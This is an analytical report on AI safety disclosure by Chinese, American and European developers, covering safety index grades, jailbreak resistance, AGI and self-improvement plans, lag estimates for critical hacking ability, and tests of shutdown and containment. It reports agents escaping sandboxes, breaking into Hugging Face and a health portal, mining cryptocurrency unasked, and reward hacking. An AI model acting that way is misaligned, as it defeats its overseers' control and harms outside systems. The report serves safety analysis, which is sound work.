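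Mistral's result is the best evidence against attributing low rankings to a company's nationality. Mistral is a European company that releases many models with open weights, and in July it came last in the index, behind all three Chinese companies. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that Mistral told AFP the index was designed for closed models and penalises open ones. Mistral argues that companies using an open-weight model decide how to adjust and deploy it, and can build the safety controls their situation requires.

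Mistral has a point about some indicators. One covers whether a company stops customers from fine-tuning away its safeguards, which nobody can fully do once people have downloaded the weights. But Mistral could publish dangerous-capability tests, invite outside testers before a release or set up a whistleblower policy without closing its models. If customers have to build the controls, as Mistral argues, test results matter even more, because those customers need to know what the model can do. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not answered the questionnaire.

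Meta, which built its reputation in open models with Llama, received a D+ for risk assessment, better than any Chinese company's grade but well below OpenAI's. The institute reports that Meta had carried out more internal and outside evaluations than before, though none for manipulation. The grade covers the whole company, so it is only indirect evidence of how well Meta documents its open releases.

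Neither open weights nor Chinese origin is enough to explain thin disclosure. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss with one more test than a closed OpenAI model, and Mistral, a French company, did not rank above Z.ai and Alibaba. These are comparisons of single companies, and a lack of money could also explain some of the results, since testing is expensive and Mistral and DeepSeek are much smaller than Google, though it is a poor explanation for Alibaba.

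Expectations probably matter more than either. The institute noticed that American companies published fuller safety frameworks as US and European legal deadlines approached. Chinese companies are under no similar pressure to publish. Law doesn't fully explain the difference, because Mistral received an F even though it says it complies with the EU's AI Act.

The index doesn't grade any Chinese developer that keeps its models closed, so it can't be used to separate the effect of conditions in China from the effect of open release. SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available, so its data could help. If closed Chinese models had as few safety results as open ones, that would suggest that conditions in China explain the shortage, while a much higher rate among closed models would suggest that open release does.

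### Gaps in the American record

The American leaders' documents are much fuller, but the index also describes serious omissions. No company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. In such a trial, one group attempts a task, such as planning laboratory work, with the model's help and another without it, to measure how much the model helps. Benchmark scores are a weak substitute. Almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and Google DeepMind's model cards gave less detail than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

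OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Customers could still have the results before launch, but the testing could not protect OpenAI during that internal use. The delay matters more now that agents can do damage from inside a developer's network.

Even with these shortcomings, the leaders disclose more about their safety testing than the Chinese companies do. Customers can check a late or incomplete evaluation, and the reviewers could criticise OpenAI's timing only because OpenAI had disclosed it.

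### Rankings of behaviour

A model can behave well even if its company publishes little. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that Chinese models ranged from excellent to poor in tests by the company Holistic AI. The table shows each model's percentage of safe answers and the percentage of jailbreak attempts it resisted.

| Model | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | over 99 | 100 |
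| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | over 99 | 100 |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94 | 87 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 94 | 84 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 87 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 81 | 42 |

MiniMax matched Claude in Holistic AI's tests, although Colville considers it the least open of the Chinese developers about its agents' misbehaviour in training. The two Qwen models were 52 points apart on jailbreaks, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will perform. A perfect score mainly shows that Holistic AI's attacks were not strong enough to distinguish between the best models.

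On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a larger ranking of this kind. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. The score uses four public evaluations and a new one that applies common adversarial techniques. The harmful requests concern things that almost everyone condemns, so a model does not lose points for its politics.

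Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally, without filters. This realistically reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but an open model's low score may reflect the missing filter as much as the training. CAISI's comparisons have the same problem. A separate ranking for open-weight models avoids it and is better for comparing a Chinese model with an American or European one that people can also download.

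## What missing disclosures imply for developers that aim at general AI

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are all trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and Alibaba says its models have begun to improve themselves with little human help. None of the three appears to have published a plan for controlling such a system. They may still have one, and press reports suggest that some testing goes on in private, but outsiders have nothing to check. If Chinese models keep following American ones as closely as they have so far, then in the first half of 2027 an open-weight model could match the hacking ability that OpenAI now rates as critical.

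### What the companies say they are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence would do nearly all of it better than people.

DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors at a meeting in the summer of 2026 that the company puts AGI ahead of profit and will probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Fortune (2026) also reports both statements, though Bloomberg had not verified the leaked transcript. Liang reportedly paused a funding round out of anger at the leak, which makes a forgery unlikely. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double every department to become a "driving force" in AGI.

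Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, set out similar aims in a letter to employees. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that his "Touch High" plan puts AGI research ahead of short-term sales. Its four technical priorities are long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and "extreme safety governance". Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions, as a major direction for safety research. Colville writes that Tang has also named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own intelligence, as Z.ai's goal.

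Alibaba has described its aims in the most detail. In a 2025 speech, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), chief executive Eddie Wu described three stages on the way to superintelligence. Models first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve themselves by building their own training systems and redesigning their own architecture. Wu thought the industry was in the second stage. A year later, Alibaba reported progress towards the third. Qwen3.8-Max spent a month in fully automated runs, designing experiments, checking data and diagnosing errors. It completed 33 cycles and raised its Artificial Analysis score, a general measure of capability, from 40 to 45, according to the company announcement in Vietnam Investment Review's *Alibaba targets 10 trillion parameters with next-generation Qwen 4 model* (2026). Alibaba also plans a model up to four times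 the size of its current flagship, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026).

Alibaba's announcement does not mention any check for reward hacking, in which a model finds shortcuts to a higher score. The omission is odd because its Qwen team had argued three months earlier that prolonged training towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking.

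In his 2025 speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with superintelligence. He answered that Alibaba was "optimistic about the future", and described coding tools that build a system overnight and agents working around the clock in every home and factory. He did not explain what would keep those agents under human control. By September 2026 he was predicting that machines would eventually do 99.9% of all thinking, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip* (2026).

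A plan for control would at least have to state which abilities require stronger safeguards, how the company tests for them and who can stop a training run or a release. Z.ai had not published a safety framework by the time of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Tang's letter names a line of research, which is more than Liang or Wu offered. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Alibaba's principles include privacy and human oversight, and that DeepSeek advises restricting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks and having a person approve important actions. These rules are sensible for today's products, but they are not a plan for controlling a system that can outthink its supervisors.

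### Unpublished tests and new safety teams

A company that publishes no safety results may still have done safety testing. DeepSeek released none for R1 for almost eight months, but it was collecting some during that time. It says it now carries out safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development, according to Mint. The source who told the South China Morning Post about its internal tests in 2025 said they covered self-replication and cyberattack in particular, which are sensible subjects for a company pursuing AGI. Alibaba and Moonshot have also said they test their systems regularly and update their safeguards, The Straits Times reports.

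ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went further in October 2026, when its AI research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team. Seed plans to hire ten researchers at first and has promised them computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The team's work will include automated attacks, tools to monitor and explain models' behaviour, and test environments for agents. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reports that Seed also wants independent testing.

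The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called ByteDance's Seed the first Chinese frontier laboratory to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. If that is right, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no such department at the time, although other teams there may have been doing the same work. ByteDance's promise of computing power is encouraging because safety research on large models is expensive, but the company has so far announced jobs and no results.

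How much outsiders can infer from silence depends on how often companies publish when they do test. Suppose that half of all developers run serious tests, that a share p of those publish the results, and that the other half have nothing to publish. The share of silent developers that tested is then:

(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)

If half of developers test their models and 90% of those publish the results, only 9% of the developers that publish nothing have tested, so silence is strong evidence that a company did not test. If only 10% of those that test publish, the figure rises to 47%, barely below the initial half. Chinese developers rarely publish, so the silence of any one company is weak evidence about what it did. Nor does silence suggest that the company tested, because the 47% depends almost entirely on the initial guess that half of developers do.

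Outsiders also cannot rely on a test they cannot see, even if they believe it took place. If the model did not copy itself in DeepSeek's reported self-replication test, it may have lacked the ability, refused to try or had poor tools. To tell which, a reader would need to know which version DeepSeek tested, whether that version's refusals had been removed and how many attempts there were. The reader would also need to know what result would have stopped the release, because a company that sets no limit in advance can explain away any score. Outsiders also would not have known if DeepSeek had dropped the test before releasing V4.

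### Whether silence means there is no plan

Critics could argue that an unpublished plan for controlling superintelligence is not credible. Alibaba publishes targets for model size and for data-centre capacity as far ahead as 2032, so it is willing to disclose long-range plans. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on the leaked minutes of Liang's four-hour meeting, notes that the dangers of AGI never came up. Most of the people a failure could harm have no connection with these companies and no reason to accept a private assurance.

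The investor meeting is weaker evidence than it first appears. Training on Chinese chips drew the most questions, and a founder who is raising money has little reason to bring up dangers. Companies may also have a political reason to keep quiet, since Chang and Hsiao attribute their secrecy to Beijing's caution about AI risks. A company could have a good plan and still decide that publishing it would be unwise.

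However, secrecy is a bigger problem for an open-weight developer, because a plan for a system it intends to give away depends partly on hosts and users, who can't follow instructions they haven't seen. The only important step DeepSeek could take alone is to withhold the weights of a dangerous model. Press reports of Liang's pledge don't mention an exception for dangerous models, and ChinaTalk thinks he assumes that AGI itself will be open.

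### How long the lag might last

Huawei's Eric Xu suggested that Chinese developers might need further advances before they had incidents like OpenAI's. A serious argument for this view is that the harm an agent can do depends on its ability, and American companies usually reach a dangerous ability first. Chinese companies can then learn from the American companies' mistakes, and everyone else has some time to fix vulnerable software.

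Alex Mallen of Redwood Research accepts part of this argument. According to The Straits Times, he told Reuters that the Chinese cases are "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". But he expects misbehaviour to become harder to deal with as the systems improve, so in his view the lag only delays the danger.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own risk scale. To estimate the length of the postponement, the table starts from that date and adds the lags that officials and evaluators have estimated for earlier Chinese models.

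| Basis for the estimate | Lag | Comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese internet regulator, on Kimi K3 | 3–6 months | December 2026 to March 2027 |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2's cyber ability | 4 months | January 2027 |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 overall | 6 months | March 2027 |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | 8 months | May 2027 |

CAISI's estimates, which measure the time between releases of models with similar scores, give a range from January to May 2027. The regulator's figure is less reliable because it comes from a foreign diplomat who spoke to Reuters anonymously about a conversation with Chinese officials.

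UK AISI also found that summer that GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which implies a lag of about four months. Chinese models did less well at complete attacks in its joint tests with CAISI in July. K3 scored zero on complete browser exploits. Any older US model that also scored zero could be its match, so the result sets no upper limit on the lag for that kind of work.

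More recent evidence fits the shorter estimates. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that a new Moonshot model released in the autumn scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from its training. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 in June, so a lag of four or five months seems plausible for hacking in general, though this is less certain for the hardest attacks.

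The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

- **An overall lag applies to hacking.** It may not. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but four in cybersecurity, while V4 Pro was much weaker at hacking than at mathematics.
- **A model with similar average scores can do the same hardest tasks.** A model could match Astra on most cyber benchmarks and still fail at the attacks that led OpenAI to call it critical.
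- **The lag stays the same.** Better access to chips would shorten it, and tighter export controls would probably lengthen it.
- **Someone releases the weights at full strength.** Alibaba has kept its newest flagship closed, and Tencent and Moonshot have weakened their models' cyber abilities before release.

Only the last assumption could easily move the date by years, because it depends on a decision rather than on technical progress. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier of cyber capability offers limited reassurance, because a model could match Astra without breaking that promise.

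The same arithmetic gives a rough date for Xu's suggestion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so Chinese agents of similar ability might appear between November 2026 and March 2027. The dates could be somewhat later, because OpenAI's model was experimental and CAISI measures lags between public releases. Either way, a company that waited until its agents reached that level to start working on containment would have very little time. Xu told reporters that developers had to balance progress with managing risk.

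### What state oversight can do

Chinese companies may publish little because they answer first to the government, which can constrain them far more than a voluntary system card does. Webster argues that the government could stop any weight release it considered too dangerous. Officials are also paying attention to AI risks. Xi Jinping ended his July 2026 speech on AI by calling for better measures against loss of control. The Straits Times reports that in September Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, said models' escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". Government guidance from May says that agents in sensitive fields could face extra testing and product recalls.

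But the government can use its power well only if it knows which release to stop. The tests that public services must pass deal mainly with content. In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers* that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models independently. This may have changed since June 2025.

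Other Chinese institutions do test for dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory added a self-replication test for agents with limited resources to its risk assessment in February 2026, and it also tested ways to reduce the risks it had identified, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). This work is useful, but developers do not have to wait for the results before releasing a model.

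China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* is blunter. A scientist quoted in Nature had called DeepSeek the most regulated AI company in the world, yet in late 2025 the project's staff could jailbreak R1 in about five minutes and get instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. They also got poor results on DeepSeek's own website, where its filter was presumably running. UK AISI had reported that some unnamed models took up to seven hours to jailbreak. The two times are not directly comparable because the testers and methods differed, but R1 is a clear case of heavy regulation failing to produce strong safeguards.

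State oversight also applies only within China. The government could make a company recall an agent from Chinese phones or cloud services, but it could not recall weights that people in other countries had already downloaded.

### Outside scrutiny of open weights

If Li Xiaojian of Fangcun is right, a developer's silence matters less when its weights are open, because outsiders can find out for themselves. Much of the evidence on R1, GLM-5.2 and K3 supports him. Researchers don't need the developer's permission to examine an open model's internal workings, or to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them. Hanna Foerster, a computer science PhD student at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed providers give special access to researchers who study cyber defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

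However, outsiders cannot recover the full training data from the weights, or see what the agents did during training. Outside testing also usually comes too late to influence a release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the weights came out, which is fairly quick for such careful work. But a month was long enough for Qwen3.8-Max to go through 33 cycles of self-improvement. If developers start releasing models at anything like that pace, evaluators will often be reporting on versions that few people still use.

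Dong Yinpeng, Li's colleague and Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that if AI helps to develop the next generation of AI, safety supervision may have to extend to the development process. That would require access inside the company, which open weights do not provide. Dong also thinks that training alone cannot make an agent safe, and that agents need outside monitoring while they run. With an open-weight model, that monitoring is up to whoever runs it.

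### Long system cards and serious incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about safety than Chinese developers do, yet both disclosed cybersecurity incidents involving their agents in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Reuters found no evidence that agents using Chinese models had escaped to the wider internet. A defender of the Chinese companies could fairly question what publishing test results had achieved.

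The incidents show that a company can publish a long system card and still lose control of its agents. A card describes how a model behaved in tests, but containing an agent depends on permissions, network settings and people watching the logs. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation of an experimental model, so a card published at launch would have come too late to prevent it.

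Incident records from the United States and China are hard to compare because American companies run more capable agents and Chinese companies have to report serious incidents only to the authorities.

The American incidents are also a bad sign for Chinese developers. OpenAI tested extensively for safety and still failed to contain its agents. A company with less visible safety work has no obvious reason to expect to do better once its agents are equally capable. It can at least learn from what the Americans disclosed, as the Chinese authorities seem to have done in their latest safety framework.

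### Why refusal scores are a poor guide to control

Excellent refusal and jailbreak scores for the next DeepSeek or Z.ai model would be good news for customers, but would give little indication of whether a more capable system would stay under control. These scores measure how a model responds to harmful requests, while loss of control usually involves an agent doing something nobody asked for. ROME, for example, mined cryptocurrency without being asked to.

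A model can resist misuse well but be hard to control, or the reverse. An easily jailbroken model can help criminals, but it may still shut down promptly when told to. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, but its successor, GLM-5.3, was the model most prone to leaving its sandbox in Alibaba's comparison. The GLM results come from different versions, so they are only suggestive.

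Refusal test scores become even less relevant as models become more capable. A refusal test usually ends after a single reply, while an agent that works for days has many chances to notice a fault in its sandbox. A more capable agent is more likely to know how to exploit that fault, and more likely to recognise an artificial test. Good behaviour from a model that could not have escaped its sandbox is weak evidence of how a model that could escape would behave.

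Tests of control itself, such as Fangcun's shutdown tests, are more relevant, but even a perfect result doesn't rule out rare failures. If an agent behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the 3 million sandboxes that one unit of DeepSeek's platform runs each day would produce about 9,000 failures a day. Most would probably be harmless, but a single failure by a sufficiently capable agent might be enough to cause serious damage.

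Developers therefore need to test shutdown, escape and sabotage in scenarios that the model has not read about, and to show that their containment still works when the model misbehaves. Interpretability, which interests Tang, could help with the tests, because studying a model's internal workings might reveal whether it behaves well only when it suspects it is being evaluated.

### Zeng Yi's condition for superintelligence

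Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and was one of the graders for the Future of Life Institute's index, argued on 30 September 2026 that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable. Such a rule would make it much harder for developers to leave their safety testing undisclosed. His article appeared in Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which educates Communist Party officials. According to Colville, he compared the possible catastrophe to Chernobyl and urged officials to act before a crisis.

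Zeng also wants developers to build security into AI from the start and keep people involved in any recursive self-improvement. He recommends international agreement on safety red lines and advises against putting AI into every part of life. Alibaba's month of "fully automated" self-improvement seems to conflict with his advice on self-improvement, unless people supervised the runs in ways the company did not mention.

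Zeng's main proposal would require a developer to show that its system is controllable before going ahead. At present, a developer can publish nothing and carry on, and critics have to show that its model is dangerous.

The rule's effect depends on whether it covers development as well as deployment. In Colville's account, Zeng's general argument covers both, but his first recommendation mentions only deployment. A rule limited to deployment would not have prevented ROME's mining or the attack on Hugging Face, since both happened before release. It would still affect open-weight models if publishing the weights counted as deployment.

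Zeng wants scientific confirmation of safety and controllability, but no agreed test for either exists. If officials set the standard too high, the rule would amount to an indefinite ban, and if they accepted refusal scores, it would achieve very little. Another objection is that slowing down could preserve the US companies' lead, as Chinese researchers and state media have argued in response to American calls for a slowdown. Zeng's call for shared red lines partly answers this, because a rule that bound both countries would not favour either as obviously.

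Colville expects many of these ideas to be new to party officials and thinks they could conflict with the commercial pressure on the industry to produce results quickly. Zeng's article is advice to those officials, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are free to ignore it unless the government makes it mandatory.
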